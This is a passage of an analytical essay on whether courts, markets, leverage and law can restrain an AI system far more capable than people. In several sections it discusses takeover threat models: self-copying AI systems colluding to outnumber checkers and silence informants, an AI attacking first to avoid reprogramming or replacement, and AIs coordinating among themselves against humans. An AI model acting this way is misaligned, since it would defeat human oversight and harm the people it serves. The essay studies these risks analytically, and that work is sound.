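where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* judges are right. Take three judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 101 such judges, it is right about 98 per cent of the time. Condorcet's *jury theorem* is that whenever *p* is above one half, adding judges makes the majority more reliable, and its reliability approaches certainty.

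When *p* is below one half, adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right. If each judge is right 45 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 42.5 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 16 per cent. An adversary therefore doesn't have to fool any judge completely. Lowering every judge's accuracy from 60 to 45 per cent would change a court of that size from nearly always right to usually wrong, and the drop would be hard to notice in any one judge.

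The theorem also assumes that judges make their mistakes independently, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why they rarely do. A secret ballot stops judges from copying each other's votes, but they have still heard the same witnesses. Suppose that in 80 per cent of cases the evidence is sound, and each judge is right 70 per cent of the time. In the other 20 per cent a convincing witness lies, and each judge is right only 20 per cent of the time. Each judge is then right in 60 per cent of all cases. If their mistakes were independent, a majority of 101 judges would be right 98 per cent of the time. But the majority is almost always right when the evidence is sound and almost always wrong when the witness lies, so it is right only 80 per cent of the time, and adding judges can't improve on that. If the adversary plants a convincing liar in half of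 all cases, the majority is right only half the time.

Some correlation between voters' errors does little harm. Pivato (2017) proves in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* that a suitable voting rule still yields the right answer in a very large group if the average covariance between those errors becomes small as the group grows. This could happen if each voter shared sources with only a few others, but not if everyone relies on the same source, as many of Madoff's investors did when he told them that the SEC had examined him.

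Institutions can protect themselves by having different people gather evidence separately. A much more capable adversary would presumably look for any sources those people still shared.

### Experiments on group intelligence

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is the basis for the idea of general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested whether the same is true of groups. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave the groups tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation.

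Woolley and colleagues found that groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and in their first study a single statistical factor accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation. A group's score on this factor predicted how well it then played draughts against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52. Neither the average intelligence of the group's members nor the highest individual score significantly predicted the result. Over both studies, groups scored higher when their members were better at reading emotions from pictures of people's eyes, and when a few people didn't dominate the conversation.

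If these results are right, a regulator could become noticeably more capable by changing how its staff work together, but later research gives reasons to doubt the results. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) combined results from 857 groups and found an average correlation of only 0.26 between the factor and performance on other tasks. About 80 per cent of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably. Woolley and her co-authors had reproduced the factor in every attempt, but no independent attempt had fully succeeded.

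The critics don't agree on what should replace the factor. Bates and Gupta found that members' average IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, tested 29 groups of students and found that two factors fitted the results better than one. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, many people also score near the maximum on the test of reading emotions, so the test may not distinguish between them. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) answered an earlier critique in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*.

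These researchers disagree mostly about why some small groups do better than others. Even if Woolley and colleagues are right, their experiments don't measure how far good teamwork can make up for an adversary's much greater intelligence. A small group solving puzzles for a few hours is also a poor model of a tax authority, which has specialists, written records and years to learn from its mistakes.

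### Are corporations already superhuman?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could be superhuman. *Speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster. *Collective superintelligence* combines many minds into a system far more capable than any existing organisation. *Quality superintelligence* thinks better thoughts, not just more or faster ones. AISafety.info considers corporations closest to the collective kind, though they fall well short of Bostrom's definition. A company can design every part of a smartphone, but no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with Einstein's theory of general relativity.

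Yudkowsky goes through the differences in more detail. The right-hand column below lists what he thinks a superhuman system might be able to do.

| | Corporation | Superhuman system |
|---|---|---|
| Work that divides | Far better than one person | Can add copies of itself |
| Work that doesn't divide | At best about as good as its ablest people | Can run one much larger mind |
| Speed | No faster than its staff | Can act before people react |
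| Self-improvement | Can't redesign its employees' brains | Can improve its own algorithms |
| Strategy | Outsiders can often see a better plan | Can use tactics no human has imagined |
| Unity | Directors and staff have their own interests | Copies can cooperate perfectly |
| Surroundings | Rivals, governments and partners at least as able | May be far ahead of every rival |

The last row is Yudkowsky's version of the parity claim. He also gives a separate reason why law restrains companies: it can punish the people inside them. A chief executive may go to prison even if the crime was good for the company. If a firm had a rival's boss killed, the people who risked a murder charge would get only part of the benefit. This restraint might work even on a company with far better strategists than anyone else, so the example of corporations can't show whether parity or personal punishment matters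 more.

Much of the comparison also depends on Yudkowsky's judgement that corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design. He supports this by observing that companies are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee. Many employees would agree, but this is hard to measure.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, reaches a similar conclusion by asking how much a company gains if everyone suggests an idea and it uses the best one. Suppose the quality of ideas is normally distributed, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The best of two ideas then averages about 111, the best of 100 about 150, and the best of 1,000 about 165, so the last 900 people add only about 15 points. Real companies would gain less, because colleagues tend to think of similar things.

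Someone in the group also has to recognise the best idea. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to a commentator but turned out to be very strong. Miles doubts that a company of Go players would have chosen it, even if one of them had suggested it. This problem matters less when people can test an idea easily, as with a proof that a computer can check, and more when they can only test a strategy by following it.

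Miles adds that corporations are fairly easy to control because they are slow. A large company can do an enormous amount of work in a year, but it may take weeks to react to anything, so even governments can sometimes keep up.

Others think corporations show that society can already live with artificial agents. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, points out that corporations have goals, make plans, own property and can be sued. They are also distinct from the people who run them. Apple, for example, fired its founder, Steve Jobs. Kuipers thinks that corporations can be responsible members of society and that many are.

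Some people make the same argument about markets. People produce far more through markets than they could without trade, and nobody fully understands how even a pencil is made, yet humans have lived with markets for centuries.

These examples show that something can far outperform individual people at important tasks without escaping control. However, a market has no plan of its own and doesn't try to get around a regulator, whereas corporations do. Kuipers is less sure that the law contains corporations than this use of his argument suggests. He thinks the largest negotiate with states as equals and are more powerful than most states. They can set up dummy companies to hide who is responsible, move to places with convenient laws and influence how people vote. He asks whether humans still have the power to change the laws that govern them.

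Kuipers also notes that most of a corporation's knowledge is in its employees' minds and that it depends on them for imagination. So a company can't plan anything much cleverer than its employees can think of, and any of them might report the plan to a regulator. Neither limit would necessarily apply to the company he imagines towards the end of his essay, which has no human workers or shareholders.

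### An adversary made of copies

The advantage of numbers depends on the checkers outnumbering the adversary. An AI system that can copy itself could remove that advantage without being smarter than a good lawyer. Suppose a tax authority has 50 lawyers for its most complicated cases, and the adversary runs 1,000 copies of a system, each as good as any one of those lawyers. The copies can search the whole tax code for gaps, draft a different scheme for each gap and prepare a reply to every likely objection. This work is easy to divide among many copies, so the adversary would now have the advantage of numbers.

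Copies may also find it easier to work together. Human specialists on a team have to explain what they know to each other, and some want promotion or credit. Copies start with the same knowledge and, if they have the same aims, have less reason to compete. But copies that see different information could come to disagree, and a goal such as "keep this copy running" would set them against each other.

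The biggest loss for the checkers may be informants. Twenty human accomplices, each with a 2 per cent chance of reporting a fraud in any year, have about an 87 per cent chance of exposing it within five years if they decide independently. If 20 identical copies in the same situation all make the same choice, the chance is only about 10 per cent. Adding more copies doesn't raise that chance, for the same reason that adding judges whose decisions are correlated doesn't help a court.

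The similarity of an adversary's copies is also a weakness. A thousand copies that share a blind spot are no more likely to notice it than one, so having more of them review a plan adds little. If checkers find a question or trap that exposes one copy, they can try it on the others, and it may work again. The adversary could avoid this by making its copies differ, but it would then have less reason to trust them.

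Checkers could also run copies of an AI system to restore their numbers. But they would then have the same problem with shared blind spots, and cheating might spread from one copy to another.

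## Market competition when one firm outclasses every rival

Competitors can restrain one another without cooperating or even meaning to, whereas people who check someone as a group usually have to cooperate. A baker who only wants to sell more bread still makes it hard for the baker across the street to double her prices.

Customers enforce low prices most easily, because they can compare prices before they buy. They often learn about quality only afterwards, so good quality depends on repeat business and on buyers warning each other. Honesty is even harder to enforce. For example, a driver may never learn whether a garage replaced the brake fluid unless a rival garage or a former employee tells them.

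Competition can reward dishonesty when customers want it. In New York State, drivers choose which private garage tests their car's emissions. Victor Bennett and three colleagues studied 28 million of these tests and found that garages facing more competition were more lenient. This leniency served the drivers, who were the garages' customers, but not the other people who breathed the exhaust.

### A leader with cheaper production

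Suppose that demand for a product is

P = 16 − Q

where P is the price in euros and Q is the number sold per day, in thousands. Several rivals can make the product for €10 each, and one leader can make it for less. Buyers see no difference between the versions and choose the cheapest.

Without rivals, a leader with unit cost *c* would choose the price that maximises its profit, (P − *c*)(16 − P). That price is halfway between 16 and *c*:

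preferred price = (16 + *c*) / 2

A leader with a cost of €8 would like to charge €12, but rivals with a cost of €10 would undercut it and take every sale, so it has to stay just below €10. A leader with a cost of €2 would like to charge €9. No rival can match that price without losing money, so the leader charges what it would if it had no rivals.

| | Leader's cost €8 | Leader's cost €2 |
|---|---|---|
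| Preferred price | €12 | €9 |
| Actual price | about €10 | €9 |
| Sales per day | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| Leader's daily profit | €12,000 | €49,000 |
| Buyers' daily gain | €18,000 | €24,500 |

The buyers gain the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid. They gain more with the far superior leader, as people might gain from trading with a superhuman partner. They would gain even more, €98,000 a day, if several firms could produce at €2, because the price would then fall to about €2.

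Once the leader's cost falls below €4, its preferred price is below €10, so its rivals no longer constrain what it charges. Until then, a larger cost advantage raises its profit but gives it no more freedom over its price.

A low price is therefore poor evidence that competition is constraining a firm. Suppose each leader starts collecting data about its customers, who dislike this as much as paying another 80 cents. The leader with a cost of €8 loses all its sales, because its product is now a worse deal than a rival's at €10. The other leader's product, at €9, is still a better deal than any rival's. That leader loses only the 800 buyers who no longer think the product worth buying, and its profit falls by about 11 per cent.

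A leading firm that cared only about money might choose not to collect the data. But one that wanted the data for some other purpose could afford to collect it, and its customers would have no better firm to switch to. This matters because an AI adversary's aims might have little to do with profit.

### The threat of entry

A firm with no rivals may still keep its prices low if it fears that high prices would attract some. In 1982, the economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig developed this idea into the theory of *contestable markets*. Suppose the only airline flying between two cities raises its fares. Another airline can bring in a plane, take the passengers, and move the plane to a different route when fares fall again. If the first airline expects this, it keeps fares low from the start.

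The theory depends on strong assumptions. The newcomer must be able to operate as cheaply as the incumbent and get its money back when it leaves. It must also make its profit before the incumbent cuts prices in response.

Airlines fit these assumptions less well than economists had hoped, since fares tend to be higher on routes with fewer airlines. But the threat of entry can lower fares when the potential entrant is strong. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson studied routes where the low-cost airline Southwest already served both airports but did not yet fly between them. The established airlines cut their fares on these routes, and more than half of Southwest's total effect on those fares came before it started flying the route.

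In the price example, nobody with a cost of €10 can threaten a leader who charges €9. A newcomer with a cost of €8.50 could undercut that price, but the leader can drop to €8.40 the same day and return to €9 once the newcomer has given up. A newcomer who foresees this will not build the factory. The faster the leader reacts, the less a newcomer can earn in the meantime, so a system that could reprice everything within seconds would be very hard to threaten this way.

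When one firm is far more capable than its rivals, its high profits may not attract competitors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced computer chips. Nikon and Canon, which make older kinds of lithography machine, gave up trying to build this kind. ASML's advantage includes patents, specialised suppliers and decades of experience, so we can't say how much of it is skill. But the threat of new competitors does little to restrain ASML, even though everyone in the industry can see its profits.

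### Superstar firms

Economists call companies that pull far ahead of the others in their industry *superstar firms*. David Autor and four colleagues measured the share of sales that went to the four largest firms in individual US industries between 1982 and 2012. The average share rose from about 38 to 43 per cent in manufacturing and roughly doubled in retail, to about 30 per cent.

The leading firms also seem to be improving faster than the rest. Economists at the OECD compared the most productive 5 per cent of firms in each industry worldwide with all the others. From 2001 to 2013, output per worker in manufacturing grew by about 2.8 per cent a year in the top group and 0.6 per cent in the others. Over 12 years, those rates would widen the gap by about 30 per cent. But the firms in the top group changed from year to year, so the same firms did not necessarily keep pulling away.

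Economists disagree about whether superstar firms win because they are efficient or because they face too little competition. Autor and his colleagues favour efficiency, since the industries that became more concentrated also tended to have faster productivity growth and more patents. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger emphasise market power. They estimated that in 1980 US listed companies charged on average 21 per cent more than the cost of producing one more unit, and that by 2016 this markup had risen to 61 per cent. The typical company's markup hardly changed, and the increase in the average came mainly from companies whose markups were already high.

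The size of that increase depends on the accounting. James Traina found a much smaller rise when he also counted marketing and management as costs of production. National figures can also mislead, because a national chain that opens a shop in a small town gives the town more choice while increasing the chain's share of the country's sales. However, Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon calculated that the largest firms' contribution to US productivity growth had fallen by more than a third since 2000, which is hard to reconcile with the view that superstars owe their position to efficiency.

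The price example suggests that both sides could be right about the same firm. When the leader's cost falls from €8 to €2, its markup rises from 25 to 350 per cent, but buyers pay less. The leader is both more efficient and less constrained. These studies show that some firms escape much of the pressure from rivals, but not that they do so by out-thinking them, because none of the studies measured how clever the leading firms' people are.

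### Trading with someone who knows more

Financial markets are a better place to look for the effects of out-thinking everyone else, because traders compete mostly by predicting prices, their profits are easy to measure, and they can act on a good prediction without building a factory. A trader who understood the market far better than others should be able to profit at their expense year after year.

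The other firms can protect themselves without understanding how the strongest one outperforms them. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom explained this in 1985 with a model of a dealer who offers to buy or sell a share at posted prices. Suppose the share is worth either €110 or €90, with equal probability. One customer in ten knows which, and buys or sells accordingly. The other nine trade for their own reasons and are equally likely to buy or sell.

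When a customer buys, the chance that the share is worth €110 rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55 per cent. To break even, the dealer must charge

0.55 × 110 + 0.45 × 90 = €101

By the same reasoning, the dealer pays only €99 when a customer sells. If half the customers knew the true value, the dealer would charge €105 and pay €95. The dealer loses money to the informed customers and recovers it from the rest. Economists call the problem *adverse selection*, because the customers most eager to trade are the ones the dealer should least want to trade with.

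Suppose the uninformed customers will accept losing up to €3 on a trade. Once more than 30 per cent of customers know the true value, the uninformed ones leave. Only informed customers remain, and the dealer stops trading too because no price lets it make money from them.

The dealer only has to notice the losses, and nobody has to match the informed customers' intelligence. Someone who keeps losing at poker can likewise stop playing without working out how the winner does it. This is perhaps the clearest example of a market check that needs no cognitive parity.

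Leaving protects people only if they notice they are losing and then act. India's securities regulator, which accused Jane Street of manipulating an index through options, also found that about 93 per cent of individuals trading options and similar contracts lost money over the three years to March 2024. More than three-quarters of the losers kept trading after two straight years of losses. Leaving also doesn't recover past losses, and it helps little when the other party controls something people can't do without.

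A clever winner can also encourage others to stay in the market by taking only a little from each of them. In Albert Kyle's 1985 model, an informed trader spreads purchases over time so that they are hard to distinguish from everyone else's. The trader still can't take more than the others are prepared to lose.

### The Medallion fund

Renaissance Technologies, which the mathematician Jim Simons founded and staffed largely with scientists, has probably come closest to out-thinking a market for decades. According to Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, its Medallion fund returned an average of about 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, and 39 per cent after them. The fund's trading profits exceeded $100 billion.

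The fund made this money from a very small advantage. One of its leaders, Robert Mercer, reportedly told a friend that it was right on 50.75 per cent of its trades. Someone with that success rate who bets €1 at a time will be ahead about 93 per cent of the time after 10,000 independent bets, and the fund made far more trades than that. Each of the people on the other side of those trades lost too little to have much reason to leave the market.

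Rivals knew that the fund was extraordinarily profitable and had 30 years to copy it, but they didn't compete its profits away. This counts against the idea that competitors always catch up with the cleverest participant in a market.

But the fund stayed small relative to its returns. The economist Bradford Cornell calculated that $100 invested in 1988 would have grown to about $400 million by the end of 2018, before fees. At that rate, $10 million would have become $40 trillion, more than the value of all listed US companies at the time. The fund held around $10 billion in its later years and paid out its profits. Renaissance closed it to new outside investors in 1993 and later returned the remaining outsiders' money.

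The reason is that large trades move prices. Suppose a fund expects a share to rise by 0.5 per cent, but each €1 million it buys raises the average price it pays by 0.05 per cent. If it buys *x* million euros' worth, its expected profit in euros is

10,000*x* × (0.5 − 0.05*x*)

It makes the most, €12,500, by buying €5 million worth. If it buys €10 million worth, it makes nothing, however accurate its prediction. More skill would help it find other trades, but would not let it put unlimited money into this one. Renaissance also ran larger funds for outside investors, which held shares for longer and did much worse. In 2020 Medallion reportedly gained 76 per cent, while the largest of these funds lost around 20 per cent.

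A much more capable system might find many more small advantages across many more markets, or start companies instead of trading shares. So we can infer from the Medallion fund's size how much one method could extract from the markets it used, but little about what a superhuman system could earn.

### How Long-Term Capital Management failed

Others besides the tax authority got the better of the Nobel laureates at Long-Term Capital Management. The fund looked for pairs of similar bonds with slightly different prices, bought the cheaper one and bet against the more expensive one. It made money when the prices converged. The differences were tiny, so it borrowed heavily to make the profits worthwhile. It began 1998 with about $4.7 billion of its own capital and more than $125 billion of assets, so a fall of less than 4 per cent in the value of those assets would wipe it out.

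In August 1998, Russia defaulted on part of its debt. Frightened investors around the world sold risky bonds and bought safe ones, and the price differences that the fund expected to shrink grew instead. On 21 August alone, the fund lost more than $550 million. Other firms had copied many of its trades, and as they sold the same bonds to limit their losses, they pushed prices further against it. By late September, about nine-tenths of its capital was gone. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York then arranged a meeting at which fourteen banks agreed to put in $3.6 billion in exchange for 90 per cent of the fund.

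Nobody had to out-think the fund's founders to bring this about, since the imitators were copying them and the lenders only wanted enough security for their loans. Many of the trades eventually recovered and the banks got their money back, so the founders may have been largely right about the bonds but misjudged how long they could hold them.

The fund managers' brilliance may have made the failure worse. Lenders were so impressed that they gave the fund unusually generous terms, and none knew how much it had borrowed from the others. The market check came only after the fund had grown large enough for officials to worry about the whole financial system.

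The case shows that people can be much cleverer than their rivals and still be ruined. It is weaker evidence that markets would restrain a superhuman system, because the fund failed by borrowing too much, a mistake that a more capable party would presumably avoid. Medallion also used borrowed money and survived the same year.

### How close are the AI developers?

AI companies are currently close enough to restrain each other. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranks models with an index of nine evaluations, covering coding, science, office work and general knowledge. When it launched the current version on 27 October, Anthropic was one point ahead of OpenAI, with Google further behind (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A day later, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put Google first, although only selected users could try its new model. By mid-November Anthropic led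 again, with its model Claude Fable 5.2.

The table shows the score of each company's best model. The November scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). OpenAI's score is approximate because it is the previous model's score plus the reported five-point gain.

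| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | 58 | 57 | 50 |
| 28 October | 58 | 57 | 59 |
| 18 November | 65 | about 62 | 61 |

Two models' scores rose by a point between October and November without a new release, so a difference of one point means little.

Companies can also catch up quickly. In early September, Fortune (2026) reported that Google's best model ranked only tenth on an earlier version of the index and that its flagship model was months late. Eight weeks later, Google ranked first. Long leads seem to have become rare. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top of a different index for about a year after its release in March 2023. As of August 2026, the next-longest lead had lasted little more than three months.

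The companies also compete on price. Artificial Analysis reports that OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20 per cent below its predecessor, which brought it to the same price per word as Claude Fable 5.2. Running one of the index's tasks costs $26.54 with Fable 5.2 and $6.44 with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Customers who find the leader too expensive can pay about a quarter as much for a model that scores four points lower. The leader is in the same position as the leading firm with a cost of €8 in the price example.

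Competition has done less to improve honesty. Artificial Analysis also measures how often models guess when they can't answer a factual question. The rate was 50 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 59 per cent for its higher-ranked successor, compared with 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Avoiding such guesses counts for only 5 per cent of the index, and customers who don't know the answer will rarely notice a guess.

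The rankings may make the race look closer than it is. On the previous version of the index, the leader was 3 points ahead of the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). When Artificial Analysis switched to harder tests, the gap became 12 points. That figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although its developer had not yet released it for download, and the best models that people could already download were 26 points behind. The rankings also leave out the companies' unreleased models, such as those that settled the two mathematical problems in December. Finally, competition restrains companies that want customers, but an AI system with its own aims might not care whether its developer lost business.

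To escape competition, a developer would need an advantage that its rivals couldn't copy within a few months. At present, developers can learn from one another by hiring each other's staff, reading published research and studying each other's products. An advantage might last longer if a developer kept a discovery secret, or if its rivals ran out of money or computing power.

The leading firm's own AI could also speed up its research. Suppose the firm is three months ahead when its best model lets it start working twice as fast as its rivals. Over the next year it will make as much progress as they would in two, and its lead will grow to 15 months at their pace. It would gain most by not selling that model, since rivals could learn from it. Published rankings might then still show a close race because they would leave the model out.

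## Whether mutual dependence can replace parity

Workers can restrain an employer who is much cleverer than they are by going on strike. They don't have to understand the employer's plans, because the employer needs their work. Their power to strike is a form of *leverage*, the power to withhold something another party needs or to harm it in a way it cares about. If leverage can restrain a far more capable party, legal and market checks might survive without cognitive parity.

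Unlike the powerless creatures Hume imagined, who had no leverage, humans still have a lot over AI systems, because people make the chips, run the power stations and repair the data centres. It is less clear how long that leverage will last, or how good a deal it can secure for them.

### Trading with someone who is better at everything

Economists expect trade even between very unequal parties. Suppose an AI system and a person can each spend an hour either writing software or growing rice.

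| | Software per hour | Rice per hour | Software given up for 1 kg of rice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 pages | 10 kg | 10 pages |
| Person | 2 pages | 1 kg | 2 pages |

The AI system is better at both jobs, but the person gives up less software to grow rice. Economists call this a *comparative advantage* in rice. Suppose they swap a kilogram of rice for 5 pages of software. The person then gets 5 pages for an hour's work instead of 2, and the AI system spends three minutes writing those pages instead of six minutes growing the rice. Any price between 2 and 10 pages per kilogram makes both better off, even if the AI system becomes a thousand times faster at both jobs.

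But the person may earn very little. An hour of human work is worth at most six minutes of the AI system's time. If anyone can run another copy of the system for €20 an hour, the person can earn at most €2 an hour. If the running cost falls to €1, that limit falls to 10 cents.

The person could eat their own rice instead of trading, but only if they have land. The theory assumes that each side keeps what it owns. A tenant farmer might lose a field because someone offers the landlord more for it, perhaps for solar panels to power AI systems. A farmer who owned the field would profit from the same offer, as long as the buyer has to pay.

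Comparative advantage doesn't show that a stronger party will pay for what it could steal. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* gives a rough test, under which stealing property is profitable if the property's value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds the value of anything the owner might produce with it. Suppose a field is worth €50,000 to an AI system, stealing it would cost €10,000, and the farmer's future harvests are worth €2,000 to the system. The system would then gain €40,000 by stealing the field, far more than it could get by leaving the farmer to work.

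*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's two historical examples of what the theory doesn't guarantee. It doesn't guarantee that horses would escape the glue factory once cars arrived, or that Europeans would gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land. Horses could still pull carts after 1920, but the work no longer paid for their oats. The American example involves a difference in power between groups of humans, so it shows that cognitive parity doesn't guarantee peaceful trade either.

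### Law instead of shared values

Hanson (2009) argued in *Prefer Law to Values* that a law acceptable to both humans and AIs matters more than giving AI human values, which is what many people who worry about AI want to do. He asked readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would look for people they liked, cheap goods, work that used their skills and protection from theft. They probably wouldn't choose a country by checking how its inhabitants answered a survey about values.

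Hanson argues that as long as AI systems are not vastly more capable than people, the two sides can trade without caring much about what the other wants. He expects people later to be more like retirees, with savings but few useful skills, and to depend on AI systems respecting their property. He thinks this could work if the systems keep peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves. Humans' "retirement income" could then buy them a comfortable place in a very rich world.

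Law also has a practical advantage, because outsiders can usually tell more easily whether someone has broken a rule than whether they have good values. One of Hanson's readers objected that engineers who could make an AI system value obedience to the law could presumably give it other values. That is a good objection if obedience has to be built in, but Hanson relies more on incentives, and a system might obey the law because it would lose too much by breaking it.

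The comparison with retirees is weaker than it looks. Working people protect pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves, and because their parents are already old. Retired people can also vote. An AI system doesn't expect to become human, so it would need some other reason to protect people who have nothing to offer it.

### Contracts and property for AI systems

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AI systems a reason to keep the peace. Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property. If the system has goals of its own, the developer will want to reprogram or replace it, and the system will have reason to prevent this. Each side may then do best by striking first. In an illustration with made-up payoffs, each side gets 3,000 if both leave the other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000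 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did.

A contract not to attack wouldn't solve this, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one to exchange a vaccine design for computing time. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. In their example, each small trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack, so both have a reason to keep trading.

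This calculation treats a payment in the distant future as worth as much as a payment today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades are needed, but it also puts a ceiling on what all the trades together are worth. If each round counts for a fraction *d* of the one before, endless trade is worth

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3 / (1 − *d*)

Endless trade is worth more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack only if *d* is above 0.9994. If *d* is 0.999, endless trade is worth only 3,000, so a surprise attack pays more however many rounds the parties trade. The figures are illustrative, but they show that the argument holds only if the parties are patient, trade often or gain more from each trade.

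Even when both sides are patient enough for peace to be stable, mutual attack is also stable, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights could help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

They also argue that people could remain useful for a long time after AI surpasses them at every task. Suppose an AI system's only goal is to find prime numbers, and its scarcest resource is computer chips. Steering repair robots would take computing time away from the search. People don't need chips to live, so the system gains by paying them to maintain its servers. But if energy is the scarcest resource, people compete for it just by staying alive. The system would then do better to make the repairs itself, take the world's power supply and, as they put it, "let humans starve in the dark".

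Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to moderately powerful systems, although they define these broadly. They accept that the most capable systems "may simply not need anything from humans" and might face no risk in attacking humans. They would also deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or keep their activities fully private. Their proposal therefore still depends on enforcers who can tell what an AI system is doing.

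Peace can also be a poor deal for the weaker side. Salib and Goldstein consider a war that destroys 20 per cent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would accept an even split. If the AI system instead has a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war destroys only 1 per cent, it can expect about 98 per cent from fighting, so it won't accept a peace that leaves humans more than about 2 per cent.

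### A city run by mice

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea that law would protect humans from far more capable systems. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a city whose laws make mice its rulers. The mice own most of the property and make decisions by running across a board marked with the options, and the human residents are supposed to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares can't say when or how this arrangement would end, but they are confident that humans would soon hold nearly all the power.

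Hanson could answer that AI systems need law to deal with each other, and that a system that stole from humans would lose the trust of the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares think the systems could keep agreements among themselves and leave humans out. The other systems might not see taking from humans as theft, just as people don't consider a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his own hen. Two AI systems might also build trust in ways that humans can't, such as by inspecting each other's minds or jointly building a new system to represent them both. Humans probably couldn't tell whether a proposed design for such a system would cheat them.

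Hart's example of slave owners gives this argument some support, because the owners respected one another's interests but not those of their slaves, who were fully able to understand a contract. But AI systems may differ a lot in strength, and a weaker system might defend humans' property because it doesn't want the strong to get used to taking from the weak. That would help humans only if the other systems saw taking from humans as similar to taking from weaker AI systems.

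The mouse example also leaves out how the arrangement begins. The mice only ever had power on paper, whereas humans currently control the courts, the factories and the electricity supply. So the example is stronger evidence that law alone can't preserve people's power than that people must lose it.

### When would a stronger party hold back?

Economists have tried to work out when a stronger party would take everything. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) starts with an economy in which anyone can take all the property of anyone weaker without losing anything. If an AI system is stronger than every individual human and always wants more, it ends up with everything.

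That result follows almost directly from the assumptions, because Gans rules out coalitions. Joining forces was one of the two ways Hobbes's weak people could kill the strongest. In Gans's economy, an AI system only has to be stronger than each person individually and doesn't have to be stronger than all of them together.

Gans's main conclusion is more hopeful. He assumes that an AI system starts with no power and can become powerful only by switching on another AI that specialises in acquiring power. The new AI would be stronger than the first and would take its resources. So a system whose only goal is to make paperclips won't switch it on, and has to get its metal by trading. Gans acknowledges that this protection disappears if the system can instead improve itself while keeping its original goal, and he leaves open how likely that is.

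Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers an AI that doesn't care about humans but wants the zinc they produce. If humans can credibly punish theft, the AI buys the zinc. If they can't punish theft but can move to a rival AI's territory, it takes less so that they stay, much as a firm keeps prices down when customers can leave. If they can do neither, a patient AI still takes only part of what they produce, so that they keep producing.

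Let *S* be what the system gets from taking everything once, *s* what it gets in each later period after doing so, and *T* what it gets per period from a sustainable tax. If *d* is the value it puts on next period relative to this one, it prefers to tax when

*d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Suppose *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 10. The system then taxes if *d* is at least 70/90, or about 0.78.

Thompson expects an AI system to be patient because it can make backups and has no natural lifespan. But a system that expects its developer to replace it within months could be very impatient. Thompson also assumes that stealing reduces what the system gets later, so *s* is below *T*. This is reasonable if only human miners would dig up the zinc. But if the system could take over the mines and dig up more zinc itself, *s* would be larger than *T*, and even endless patience wouldn't stop it from stealing.

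Humans have one last option in Thompson's model, even if the system has no long-term interest in them. They can produce only what they need for themselves, leaving little to steal. A system that wants more zinc and can wait for it then has to pay in advance. This option fails if the system can easily get zinc elsewhere.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a system that is impatient and that humans can't punish or escape. An outcome short of the worst can still be terrible. Thompson says the same reasoning applies to a slave owner, who has a selfish reason to feed slaves and keep them healthy.

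### How much dependence is enough?

A strong party may therefore keep the peace and still leave humans much worse off than before. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, works out when humans would end up at least as well off as they were before AI. The model treats humanity and the AI population as two parties dividing one unit of resources. It depends mainly on three numbers:

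- The AI's *independence* is the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without human help. At 0 it can produce nothing alone, and at 1 it doesn't need humans.
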